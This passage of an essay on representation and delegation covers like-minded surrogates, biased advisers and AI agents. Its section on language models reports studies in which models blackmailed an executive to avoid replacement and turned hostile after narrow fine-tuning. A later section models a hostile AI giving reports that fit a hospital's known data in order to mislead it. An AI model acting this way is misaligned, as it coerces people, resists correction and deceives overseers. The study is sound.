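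Being responsive to sanctions is different from being responsive to what someone thinks, though the two are easy to confuse. Andrew Rehfeld's *Representation Rethought* (2009) separates three matters that the old contrast between trustees and delegates combines: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement she relies on, and how responsive she is to sanctions. Each can vary independently, so there are eight combinations. A gyroscopic representative relies on her own judgement and is hardly responsive to sanctions, but she may aim at the good of the whole country or only at benefits for one group.

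Whether a representative tracks a person's judgement depends on whose judgement she relies on. A loyal friend who rings the person before every vote tracks their judgement, even though nobody is threatening her. A politician terrified of losing her seat may not track voters' judgement at all, if she relies on her own guess about what they will punish and would have guessed the same whatever they thought.

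### How alike they have to be

A simple calculation shows when a like-minded agent is a better choice than majority rule. Take a decision with two options, and let p be the share of people who would choose the more popular one. The person and the agent come from the same population, and r is the correlation between their choices, which is 0 for two strangers and 1 for a perfect match. Two strangers would both choose the popular option with probability p². Correlation adds rp(1 − p) to this, the covariance of two yes-or-no choices with the same p. It adds the same amount to the chance that both choose the other option, so

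P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)² + 2rp(1 − p).

The agreement rate is what we would get if the agent gave the person's own answer a fraction r of the time and a random stranger's answer otherwise. At p = 0.7, a stranger agrees with her only 58% of the time, while majority rule agrees 70% of the time. Setting the formula equal to p and solving for r shows that the agent does better than majority rule when

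r > 1 − 1/(2p).

| Share choosing the popular option | A stranger agrees | Majority rule agrees | Correlation needed to beat majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | above 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 0.38 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 0.47 |

The agent and majority rule give different answers only when the agent favours the unpopular option. In those cases, following the agent is worthwhile if the person is more likely than not to favour the unpopular option too. The correlation between agent and person needed for this rises with the size of the majority but never exceeds 0.5.

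A like-minded agent that does no better than majority rule on average still helps different people. At p = 0.7 and r = 0.29, both agree with 70% of people, but like-minded agents agree with about 79% of the majority and half of the minority, whereas majority rule never agrees with the minority. Someone who knows that her tastes are unusual therefore has good reason to prefer a like-minded agent, even one that matches her rather poorly.

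The agent may also come from a different population than the person. Mansbridge notes that representatives are usually more educated than the people who elect them. If 70% of voters favour a policy but only half of the available candidates do, a candidate's views have to correlate with the voter's by about 0.44 to beat majority rule, compared with 0.29 if 70% of candidates also favoured it.

A high agreement rate can mean little, as a study of emergency stroke care shows. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports 200 pairs in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical stroke scenarios and relatives, acting as surrogates, predicted their answers. When the choice was between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a rule that gave it to everyone would have been right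 97.5% of the time. The correlation between the surrogates' answers and the patients' was only 0.18, well below the 0.49 needed to match that rule. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. When the alternative to tPA was a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right 87% of the time, while a rule that always predicted refusal of the procedure would have been right 90.5% of the time.

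Correlation also complicates the test for tracking that compares people with the same case facts who want different things. Like-minded agents score exactly r on that test, although they have never asked anyone anything. They do so because some unrecorded influence, perhaps a shared religion or years of nursing a parent, made the person and the agent alike. If we could list all these shared influences and hold them fixed, the correlation would disappear. A rule that used the list would do at least as well as a like-minded friend, who is valuable because nobody has the list.

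### Using one's own view as a guide

An agent that resembles the person can match their judgement by relying on its own view. Psychologists call this projection and long regarded it as a mistake. Lee Ross and colleagues named it the false consensus effect in 1977, after finding that people who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't.

Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that such estimates can be rational. A woman who knows nothing about a population except her own answer has a sample of one. If she starts out thinking that every possible share of people giving that answer is equally likely, then by Bayes's rule she should estimate that two-thirds of people would answer as she does. A man who gave the opposite answer should estimate that one-third would answer as she does. They disagree, so at least one is wrong about the population, but neither has reasoned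 badly.

People seem to project their own views onto others more than reasonable inference allows. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, and then what percentage of adults would agree. For every statement, students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than students who didn't. To separate error from reasonable inference, the researchers checked whether each student overestimated agreement more for the statements she endorsed than for the others. On average students did, with a correlation of 0.16 between endorsing a statement and overestimating agreement with it. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the true figure after each estimate reduced it. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when students learned that 20 randomly chosen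 people had all given the same answer.

But those students were estimating the views of the whole adult population. An agent that acts for one person needs to predict a particular person, perhaps one close to it. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, had people predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student or their own spouse, and worked out how much weight each predictor should have given to their own attitudes. Of those who predicted consumers, 63% relied too much on their own attitudes, compared with only 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Across all groups, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied on their own attitudes more. They had trouble identifying what else they knew about the other person that was relevant, and using it consistently.

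Relatives have a mediocre record of predicting patients' wishes, and they do project their own wishes onto the patient. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in romantic relationships predicted that their partners would make end-of-life decisions similar to their own. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the wishes of the people they were predicting. Yet they also found that surrogates who projected were right more often than surrogates who predicted the opposite of what they wanted themselves. Telling a relative to set her own wishes aside is therefore good advice only if she has something better to go on. A remark the patient once made about a dying neighbour might be a better guide than the relative's own wishes, but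 a vague impression of the patient's character might not.

A relative whose own wishes are unusual should be more cautious about using them to predict the patient's. If nine in ten people would refuse a treatment that she would accept, she should predict acceptance only if the correlation between her wishes and the patient's on such questions exceeds 0.44.

### Finding someone similar

All of this assumes that the person can tell who resembles her. In matters of taste such as films or food, the only evidence may be a few things that both people have tried. In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) compare ways of using other people's experience, including methods from recommender systems, in simulations on a large real dataset. In the version they published in 2018, experienced people did best by relying mainly on others who seemed similar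 to them. People with little experience couldn't judge similarity reliably and did better by choosing what was popular, even though tastes differed. How much experience someone needed before relying on similar people worked better depended partly on how mainstream her tastes were.

Two people's answers can match closely by chance. Suppose a newcomer compares herself with 100 people on ten questions that divide the population evenly, and that their answers are unrelated to hers. The chance that at least one of them will match her on nine or more questions is about two in three. If she makes that person her guide, they will have only a 50% chance of agreeing on the next question. She could reduce this risk by comparing more answers or considering fewer candidates.

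People with unusual tastes have the most to gain from a like-minded guide, because the popular choice suits them badly, but such guides are also hardest for them to find. Until they find one, neither looking for a guide nor following the popular choice works well for them.

A voter choosing a candidate faces the same difficulty, and the candidates are trying to get elected. Mansbridge observes that representatives often present themselves as "just like" their constituents. She also regards election campaigns as poor sources of information. This is a serious problem for her model, because gyroscopic representation depends on voters knowing how the representative will act.

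### When the resemblance gives out

A person can change her mind after choosing her agent. Suppose that 70% of people favour the popular option on each issue, that she and her agent start with a correlation of 0.5, and that every year a tenth of her opinions change to those of a random member of the population. If the agent's opinions don't change, the correlation falls by a tenth each year. The agent still narrowly beats majority rule after five years, when the correlation is about 0.30, but no longer does after six, when it is 0.27.

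If new evidence changes a person's mind, an agent that resembles her may change with her. Two friends who weigh risks alike will probably both drop a treatment when they read that it fails more often than they thought. But they can come to disagree when only one of them has an experience that changes her mind. Illness can be such an experience, since healthy people often can't picture themselves coping with a disability. A sister who thought exactly as the patient did when both were well may be a good guide to what the patient used to think, but not to what she thinks now.

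New issues create a different problem, because two people can agree for different reasons. Suppose a patient favours radiotherapy over surgery because she hates hospitals, and her brother favours it because it is cheaper. They will agree whenever radiotherapy is cheaper and surgery means a long stay. If the hospital starts to offer surgery without an overnight stay at twice the price, she will want it but he will refuse it, and she could not have predicted this from their earlier choices.

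Mansbridge (2008), in *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation*, recommends selection particularly where agents face decisions that nobody can predict, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly. Instructions and sanctions work badly in those conditions, but past agreement is also least reliable as a guide to unpredictable decisions. The selection model requires the person to know the agent's reasons for acting as well as her voting record, and her reasons are much harder to find out.

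An agent's position can also make her judgement differ from the person's. According to Mansbridge, an official who shared the public's priorities on her first day may come to think her agency's mission more important than an informed member of the public would. Elected politicians feel pressure to favour short-term gains, so a voter who asks what she would do in a representative's place has to account for the temptations of office. The route into office also selects for certain traits, such as ambition and a willingness to spend much of one's time raising money, so the candidates who reach the ballot may already differ from the voters they resemble in other ways.

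### Models trained on human text

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might come to resemble the people who wrote it. John Wentworth (2020) gave an early version of this idea in *Alignment by Default*. A system that learns to predict human data may form a concept of human values because the concept improves its predictions. If developers then train it on an imperfect measure of what people want, it may be easier for training to build on that concept than to create a new goal. Wentworth presented this as a possibility, and recognised that training might instead teach the system to pursue the flawed measure itself.

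A model can have a concept of human values without sharing them, just as a con artist can understand his victim's values very well. For a model to work like Pettit's indicative deputy, its own choices have to match those the person would make.

There is some evidence that training on text gives models a good start in imitating human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people it had not seen better than almost all of the specialised psychological models they compared it with. But because the model was trained directly on people's choices, the result doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

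Evidence about the models' own preferences is less encouraging. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that larger models chose more consistently between outcomes, as if they had stable values. Few people would defend some of those values. For instance, GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

Further training can also change a model's apparent values quickly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This is a reason not to rely on whatever resemblance to a person a model gets from its original training text. The result also fits part of Wentworth's argument, because such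 narrow training could hardly have had so broad an effect unless the model already had some general representation of good and bad conduct.

A model's situation can affect its behaviour as much as a politician's can. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models from several developers a job handling email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Several models blackmailed him in most runs. People sometimes do such things when cornered, and human writing contains many examples, so a model could behave this way because it resembles people rather than because it differs from them.

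A model could closely resemble the people who wrote its training text without resembling a particular user, because millions of people wrote that text and they disagree. A model that answered as a randomly chosen writer would match the user's judgement only by chance, and one that always gave the most common answer would match it only where the user agreed with the majority.

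## Agents whose aims partly overlap with the person's

Most agents share some of the person's aims and have others of their own. A doctor, for example, may want her patients to recover and also want to finish work by six. If such an agent knows things the person doesn't, the person may do well to let it decide, even though it will follow its own aims rather than the person's opinion. Economists have a simple model of how far apart the two sets of aims can be before delegating stops being worthwhile.

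### An adviser with a bias

Suppose a woman wants to know what fraction of her savings to put into stocks. The right fraction depends on tax rules and market conditions that she doesn't understand, and as far as she can tell, every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be right. Her adviser knows which it is. But he earns commission on stocks, so he would always like her to hold somewhat more than she would want if she knew what he knows. The difference is his bias, b. (He may even want a fraction above 1, which would mean borrowing money to buy stocks.)

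If t is the right fraction and d is the fraction the woman ends up with, her loss is (d − t)² and the adviser's is (d − t − b)², where b is his bias. Because the errors are squared, doubling an error from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the loss. She knows his bias but can't pay him to ignore it. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) traces this model of delegation to Bengt Holmström's 1984 work.

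If she decides alone, without knowing t, her best choice is 0.5 and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the adviser choose freely, his bias makes him pick t + b, so he always misses by b and her loss is b². With a bias of 0.2, that is 0.040, less than half of what she loses alone. Delegating is better as long as b is below √(1/12), about 0.29, which is the typical size of her own error.

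She could also keep the decision and ask for advice. If she believed whatever the adviser told her, he would add 0.2 to the truth. If she expected this and subtracted 0.2, he would add 0.4, and so on. She therefore can't rely on any exact figure he gives. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium such an adviser reveals only which of several ranges the answer lies in.

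With a bias of 0.2, there can be at most two ranges, and the boundary between them must be 0.1. She then chooses the middle of whichever range he names, 0.05 or 0.55. When the right fraction is exactly 0.1, he would like 0.3, which is equally far from both of her choices. He prefers the lower choice when the right fraction is below 0.1 and the higher one when it is above, so he has no reason to lie about the range. Her average loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061.

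Her choices still average 0.5, as the right answers do, so the adviser doesn't push them upwards on average. His bias only makes his advice less informative. Both would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

With n ranges, her loss from taking advice is

1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3.

When there are two or more ranges, the second term alone is at least b², so in this model she always does better to delegate fully than to take advice that tells her anything. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that a person should prefer delegation to communication as long as the conflict of aims isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto over the agent's choice usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

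She can do better still by letting the adviser choose any fraction up to a cap of 0.8. When the right fraction is below 0.6, he chooses the fraction he prefers, which is 0.2 too high. When it is higher, he has to stop at 0.8, which is the average of the right answers between 0.6 and 1. Her loss falls to 0.029. For a bias of b, the best cap is 1 − b and her loss is b² − 4b³/3. This beats deciding alone until the bias reaches 0.5, where the cap is so low that the adviser always chooses 0.5, as she would have done herself.

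| Bias | Deciding alone | Best use of advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

According to Anesi and Seidmann, Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that no other mechanism improves on the best set of permitted options when the person can't use payments.

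*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that the best set of choices to allow the agent is a single unbroken range when the agent's preferences are close enough to the person's. Otherwise she may want to forbid something in the middle. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of American juries, which many people believe are too keen to reach a verdict. Jurors who suspect murder but aren't sure might compromise on manslaughter. Judges therefore tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that particular offence.

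Delegation also has no advantage over advice in some decisions with only two options. *Accept or Reject* analyses an agent who reports on a project that the person can take or leave. If she has no information of her own, she gets the same outcome whether she delegates or takes his advice. He recommends some poor projects along with the good ones, and she accepts them all because the recommended projects are good enough on average. She accepts more bad projects when his bias is larger.

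The adviser who decides freely responds closely to the facts but not to the woman's view. Suppose she becomes more cautious and wants 0.1 less in stocks in every case. He still chooses t + 0.2, so the bias becomes 0.3 and her loss rises from 0.040 to 0.090. Under a cap, he still doesn't respond to her change of mind, but she can lower the cap. If he only advises her, her decision will reflect her change of mind, but a bias of 0.3 is too large for him to tell her anything useful, so she has to decide without the information she needs.

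To set the right cap, she has to know how biased the adviser is. If his bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best single cap is about 0.78, slightly tighter than for a bias she knows to be 0.2, because large biases do disproportionate harm. She could instead offer several sets of limits and see which one he picks. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that this doesn't help if her utility is concave enough, roughly meaning that large errors hurt her much more than small ones. In that case, she should set the same cap whatever his bias.

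### Aims that clash only some of the time

The adviser in that model always wants a little more than the person does. Other agents want exactly what she wants in most cases and the opposite in a few. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested this kind of overlap in a laboratory experiment where participants played managers and workers.

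A manager has to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker knows which of four situations they are in. In three of the situations, the same project is best for both of them (A in one, B in another and C in the third). In the fourth, their interests conflict. The manager gets 120 points from A and 10 from C, the worker gets 10 from A and 120 from C, and each gets 80 from B. The manager can ask the worker which situation they are in and then choose, or let the worker choose from the projects the manager permits.

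If she delegates, she should permit all three projects when the chance that their interests agree is above 70%. When it is between about 52% and 70%, she should forbid C. She then loses the best project in one of the harmless situations, but a worker in the conflict situation will pick the compromise. When the chance is below about 52%, she should permit only A, which amounts to not delegating.

Managers in the experiment who delegated did set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But whether managers delegated at all was not consistently related to how often interests agreed, and many kept the decision and asked the worker instead. The workers' answers revealed more than the simplest equilibria predict. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may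 be enough to produce this pattern. If some managers take messages at face value, even a calculating worker benefits from telling the truth wherever he has nothing to gain by lying.

This is reassuring for a manager who cares about her average result, but less so for one who wants to judge a particular worker. He is honest in the situations where she could safely have let him decide, so a long record of truthful reports is weak evidence of what he will say when their interests conflict.

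### Handing over every decision

In these models the person knows what kind of decision she is handing over, but a general-purpose AI assistant may face decisions that nobody listed in advance. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to let an agent make whatever decisions it faces.

They start with an agent that has the same aims as the person but different beliefs. Suppose it expects an investment to return at least 5%. If learning this would lead her to expect at least 5% too, she trusts its expectation in that instance. She totally trusts the agent if the same holds for every uncertain quantity X and every threshold t:

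E[ X | the agent expects X to be at least t ] ≥ t.

The outer expectation is the person's own. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that she should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent that shares her aims if and only if she totally trusts it.

Anything less isn't enough. If the agent is offered a gamble that pays X and costs t, it accepts whenever it expects X to be at least t. If the person expects X to average less than t in those cases, she expects to do better by refusing the gamble herself. So if she fails to trust the agent about any quantity, there is a decision she shouldn't hand over to it.

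A person can do well to delegate to an agent even if she would disagree with it after hearing its opinion. Herrmann and colleagues describe a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be able to bet on it. Suppose the bet is a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The agent will forecast either 60% or 40%, and she thinks it is badly underconfident. She is sure that it will rain if the agent forecasts 60% and that it won't if the agent forecasts 40%. If the ticket costs 50 cents, she expects the agent to buy it only when it is going to rain, for an average gain of 25 cents, compared with nothing if she decides alone. If it costs 90 cents, the agent will never buy it, but neither would she. Whatever the price, she expects to do at least as well by delegating. Yet if she heard the agent forecast 60%, she would want to buy the ticket at 90 cents, and the agent would refuse.

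Such disagreements matter if the agent may face a wide enough range of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues prove this for agents that may differ from the person in aims as well as beliefs. If the person would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too, for every pair of acts and everything she might learn about the agent. Otherwise there is some decision she would do better to make herself.

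The proof constructs that decision by taking two acts she and the agent would disagree about and making them identical except when the agent has the beliefs and aims that lead to the disagreement. In the rain example, the ticket could cost 90 cents, with a full refund whenever the agent forecasts 40%. She would buy it without consulting anyone, because it either costs her nothing or makes her 10 cents. The agent would turn it down after forecasting 60%. She therefore loses 5 cents on average by delegating, even though the agent wants exactly what she wants.

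The refund is unusual because it depends on the agent's own state of mind. The theorem assumes that the person could face any option put together in this way, along with some technical conditions, such as that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims. A household or a hospital may never face such an option. The theorem shows that near-perfect agreement is necessary for the person to be willing to delegate every conceivable decision. It doesn't establish how much misalignment is tolerable over the decisions that an agent is likely to face.

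Even an agent that met this demanding condition wouldn't have to track the person's judgement. The condition compares the agent's preferences with the ones she has when she delegates. The agent could have acquired matching preferences by luck, and if hers changed later, it would no longer meet the condition.

### Handing over one kind of decision

A person who delegates only some decisions can tolerate larger differences if the agent knows enough to make up for them. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. On her own, she should always open it, for an average of 2.00.

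Bob has an advantage because he learns one amount that isn't in the box. If he wants what Alice wants, he will open the box unless that amount is 8, since the remaining amounts, −5 and 3, average −1. This gives Alice 2.33 on average.

But Bob's aims may differ from Alice's. In the example, opening the box gives him either 4 more than it gives her or 3 less, with equal probability. If he gets 4 more, he always opens it, and she gets 2.00. If he gets 3 less, he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, and she gets 1.83. Her average is 1.92, slightly less than the 2.00 she would get by deciding alone.

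Smaller differences wouldn't have mattered. If Bob got 0.9 more than Alice from opening the box, or 1.4 less, he would still make every decision as she would with his information, and she would still average 2.33. When there are only a few options, a bias too small to change any decision does no harm. In the investment model, however, any bias leaves the woman worse off, because the adviser can choose any fraction.

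Alice may not know whether Bob shares her aims or is the misaligned Bob of the example. If those are the only two possibilities, she should delegate when the chance that he shares her aims exceeds 20%. At 20%, delegating gives her an average of 0.2 × 2.33 + 0.8 × 1.92 = 2.00, which is what she gets without delegating. The threshold is low because she gains 0.33 by delegating if he is aligned and loses only 0.08 if he isn't.

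In another of the paper's examples, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would leave it shut, because the average is below zero. Bob again rules out one amount, but he values gains and losses in proportion to their square roots, so the $400 loss counts for much less with him than with her. An informed agent with Alice's aims would open the box only after ruling out the loss, and would make her $29.17 on average. Bob also opens it after ruling out the $25, a gamble Alice would refuse. He makes her $22.92 on average, which is still most of the benefit, despite their different attitudes to risk.

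Herrmann and colleagues then have Alice pay Bob a $50 fee, and conclude from their scoring system that she should still delegate. In plain payoffs, though, the fee costs her more than his help is worth, even if she pays it only when he opens the box.

### What the agent can get at

An agent may also be able to do things the person can't. A lawyer can file a claim that her client could not, and a broker can buy assets that aren't sold to the public. Herrmann and colleagues call this the agent's reach, the range of decision problems it can access and act on.

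They show that reach alone can make delegation worthwhile. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and the same aims. Alice faces one of three boxes at random, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the bad one shut, so she averages 0.67. Bob faces one of five at random, the same three plus two worth 2.5 and 5, and he averages 1.90. Alice should delegate to him even if he keeps up to 1.23 for himself.

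She could gain even by delegating to an agent that was trying to harm her, if the agent's worst option were still better for her than her own best option.

An agent's reach can also make delegation worse. An AI system might be capable of sophisticated manipulation, or become involved in high-stakes automated negotiations that a human would never have entered. A person could be right to trust such a system with every decision she would have faced herself and still have good reason not to delegate to it, because it would face different decisions. Limits on what the agent may do protect her partly by reducing its reach, as the cap did for the investor.

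For small decisions that recur often, Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn by trial and error whether to delegate. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm generally settled on the better choice when the payoffs didn't vary too widely. They accept that this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, since even one mistake may be unacceptable. It also relies on future decisions resembling past ones, which is doubtful for an agent whose reach is growing.

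### An AI that may be hostile

A person who doesn't know an agent's aims can limit the damage it does by restricting what it can influence. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) works out how to do this for an AI that wants either to help or to do harm.

In the paper's main example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment would help 40% of patients and harm the other 60%, but can't tell which patients it would help. Each correct treatment counts as 1, each harmful one as -1, and each patient left untreated as 0. The hospital lets the AI see one more attribute of each patient, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI reports how many people in each group need the treatment, and the hospital treats a group if the reported number is at least half the group.

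In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the hospital's average payoff is 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI would claim that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Checking this claim against established data would not expose the lie, because it agrees with everything the hospital knows (two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the overall share of patients who need treatment). The hospital would then treat the whole of the larger group, none of whom need it, and its average payoff would be −0.6 per patient.

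The hospital could instead show the AI an attribute that separates out a smaller group, just under 20% of patients. An honest AI can then identify only that many people who need treatment, so the best payoff falls to about 0.2. But a hostile AI can no longer get the larger group treated. That group contains just over 80% of patients, and only 40% of all patients need treatment, so the hospital knows that fewer than half of the group can need it. The worst payoff is therefore about −0.2.

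Fudenberg and Liang call this compromise hedging. The other options are to trust the AI fully or to distrust it completely, which means giving it no new attribute and treating nobody. The best option depends on how much weight the hospital gives to the worst case, which one could interpret as the probability that the AI is hostile. With these numbers, the hospital should trust the AI fully if that probability is below one-third, hedge if it is between one-third and one-half, and otherwise distrust the AI completely.

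Hedging works by isolating rare groups. If 25% of people need a treatment and the attribute separates out 1% of people, a hostile AI can get at most that 1% wrongly treated, because no report consistent with the 25% figure could justify treating everyone else. If half of people need the treatment, the same attribute would let the AI get the other 99% treated. The hospital is therefore most vulnerable to a hostile AI when its own knowledge gives it the least guidance, which is also when it has the most to gain from an honest one.

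These figures are bounds, not forecasts. The best case assumes that the AI is honest and that the new attribute predicts need perfectly, which few real attributes would come close to doing. Real systems are also more likely to have aims that partly overlap with the hospital's than to be perfectly loyal or perfectly malicious. In an extension, Fudenberg and Liang relax the assumption about the attribute by letting the hospital choose how informative the attribute might be. When few patients need treatment and the hospital gives moderate weight to the worst case, it should choose attributes that can prove that a patient needs treatment but can never prove that she doesn't.

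The hospital's average payoff also doesn't show which patients bear the risk. If the hospital hedges, the AI affects only patients with the rare attribute, who will gain if it is honest and suffer if it is not. These patients have the most to gain from an agent that distinguishes between people, but the hospital would also be testing the AI's loyalty on them.

### Advisers who take their own advice

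The investor's adviser overshot because of his commission. Two studies of real advisers in Canada suggest that an agent can also serve its clients badly while sincerely trying to help them.

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) compared the portfolios of Canadian households with information about the clients and their advisers. Advisers led their clients to take more risk, which raised expected returns, but did little to adapt portfolios to the person. The adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in risk than the client's own risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial sophistication did. Even after allowing for these characteristics, the adviser's personal portfolio was a good guide to the client's. Clients paid more than 2.5% of their assets a year for this service, enough to cancel the benefit of the extra risk.

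Some of the similarity could arise because people choose advisers who think as they do, which would make the adviser a like-minded agent of the kind Pettit describes. But that wouldn't explain why clients' tolerance for risk made so little difference to the investments they held. A cautious client and a bold one with the same adviser could expect rather similar portfolios.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) looked at how advisers invested their own money. The advisers traded frequently, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. Their clients did the same. After costs, both groups earned returns about 3% a year below what the risks they took would justify. The advisers went on holding such funds after they had left the industry, which suggests that they hadn't held them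 only to persuade clients to buy them.

These advisers behave like the biased advisers in the investment model, but much of their bias comes from mistaken beliefs rather than a conflict of aims. Banning commissions would do little to change the advice of someone who honestly thinks the expensive fund is best. Commissions may still contribute to the problem, since firms that sell expensive funds may prefer to hire people who believe in those funds, or may train their advisers to believe in them.

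The two studies show failures by different standards. The poor returns concern the clients' interests, and an adviser could fix them by learning more about investing, even if he still gave everybody the same portfolio. The weak link between portfolios and risk tolerance concerns the clients' judgement, and he could fix that only by paying attention to what each client wants.

If an adviser puts his own money into the funds he recommends, that is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right, and it may be a sign that he is recommending what suits him. A client would learn more about whether he tracks her judgement by asking what he recommends to people much more cautious than she is.

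## When the person chooses among the outputs

A client whose adviser recommends much the same portfolio to everyone might do better by collecting proposals from several advisers and picking one herself. The advisers don't have to respond to what she thinks, because she chooses the proposal that fits her judgement.

### Menus

Suppose each of five proposals has a 30% chance of suiting her, independently of the others. The chance that none suits her is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one does is about 83%. If she can recognise a suitable proposal, she gets a suitable portfolio about 83% of the time, although each adviser alone would produce one only 30% of the time.

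The person's final choice tracks her judgement even though no adviser does. If she had wanted something else, she would have picked a different proposal, provided someone had offered one. Among people with the same case facts, a single output produced without tracking can therefore match at most the share who hold the most common preference, while a menu of k options can match the combined share of the k most common preferences. If 40% of patients prefer one treatment, 25% another, 20% a third and 15% a fourth, the best single output matches 40% of them, the best pair 65% and the best three 85%. The best menu includes the fourth treatment only when it includes all four, which amounts to letting the patients decide.

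An average success rate of 30% can also hide large differences between people. Someone with unusual tastes might find only one proposal in twenty suitable. Five proposals would then give her a 23% chance of finding a suitable one, and she would need 35 to reach 83%.

Seeing more proposals helps much less if she can't judge them well. Suppose she approves 80% of suitable proposals and 20% of unsuitable ones, then picks at random among those she approves (or among all of them if she approves none). With five proposals, she gets a suitable one 58% of the time. Twenty proposals raise this only to 63%, because 37% of the proposals she approves are unsuitable however many she sees. If she could judge perfectly, she would get a suitable one from twenty proposals more than 99.9% of the time.

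An agent that writes the whole list of options can also use it to steer the person's choice. In the delegation models, the person set the limits and the agent chose within them. Here the agent sets the limits, so an adviser who earns commission on one fund can list it beside four that are plainly worse.

### Learning what to offer

An agent that doesn't know the person's standard can learn to offer a good set of answers from far fewer examples than it would need to learn to give a good single answer. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, study a system that is given questions and a demonstrator's answers. It also has a list of N possible standards for judging the answers, but it is never told which standard is right or how well any answer scored. It then gives k responses to each new question and is scored on the best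 one. Its average score must come within ε of the demonstrator's.

Suppose only one of two possible answers is good, and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. A system that must return a single answer has to work out which answer is slightly more common. With ε = 0.01, that takes on the order of 1/ε², or 10,000, examples. If the system may return two answers, it can return both and needs no examples. In general, Chakraborty and Ma prove that allowing two or more responses reduces the worst-case requirement from the order of 1/ε² to the order of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that means 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The demonstrator's quality doesn't matter, partly because the system only has to do about as well as he does.

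Offering more than two responses reduces the requirement further, because one part of it is proportional to log N / log k. Going from 2 responses to 16 cuts that part to a quarter. This result extends earlier work that assumed a perfect demonstrator. But the further reduction can disappear if the same menus have to score well under all N standards at once, as they would in a public system whose users judge answers differently.

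All of this credits the system for its best response, which assumes that someone can pick that response out. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when a system can learn to make the choice itself. A base model produces k responses to each question, each acceptable with probability at least γ. In the training data, someone has marked which responses are acceptable. For a new question, the system has to choose an acceptable response from k unmarked ones.

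Whether the system can learn to choose reliably depends on how varied the possible standards are. Suppose there are d pairs of responses such that, however we label one response in each pair good and the other bad, some possible standard agrees with all the labels. Hanneke and colleagues call the largest such d the alignment dimension. They prove that the system can learn to choose reliably if and only if this dimension is finite. If it is infinite, a person's verdicts on any number of past pairs can be consistent with either verdict on the next one.

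When the alignment dimension is finite, the system can learn to compare two responses and then hold a tournament. Suppose a menu has some acceptable responses and six unacceptable ones, and the system gets every comparison between the two kinds right. Each acceptable response wins at least six comparisons and each unacceptable one wins at most five, so the response with the most wins is always acceptable. The proof requires 13 responses per question to keep the failure rate below 5% when γ = 0.3. The number of marked examples needed grows roughly in proportion to k² and to the alignment dimension.

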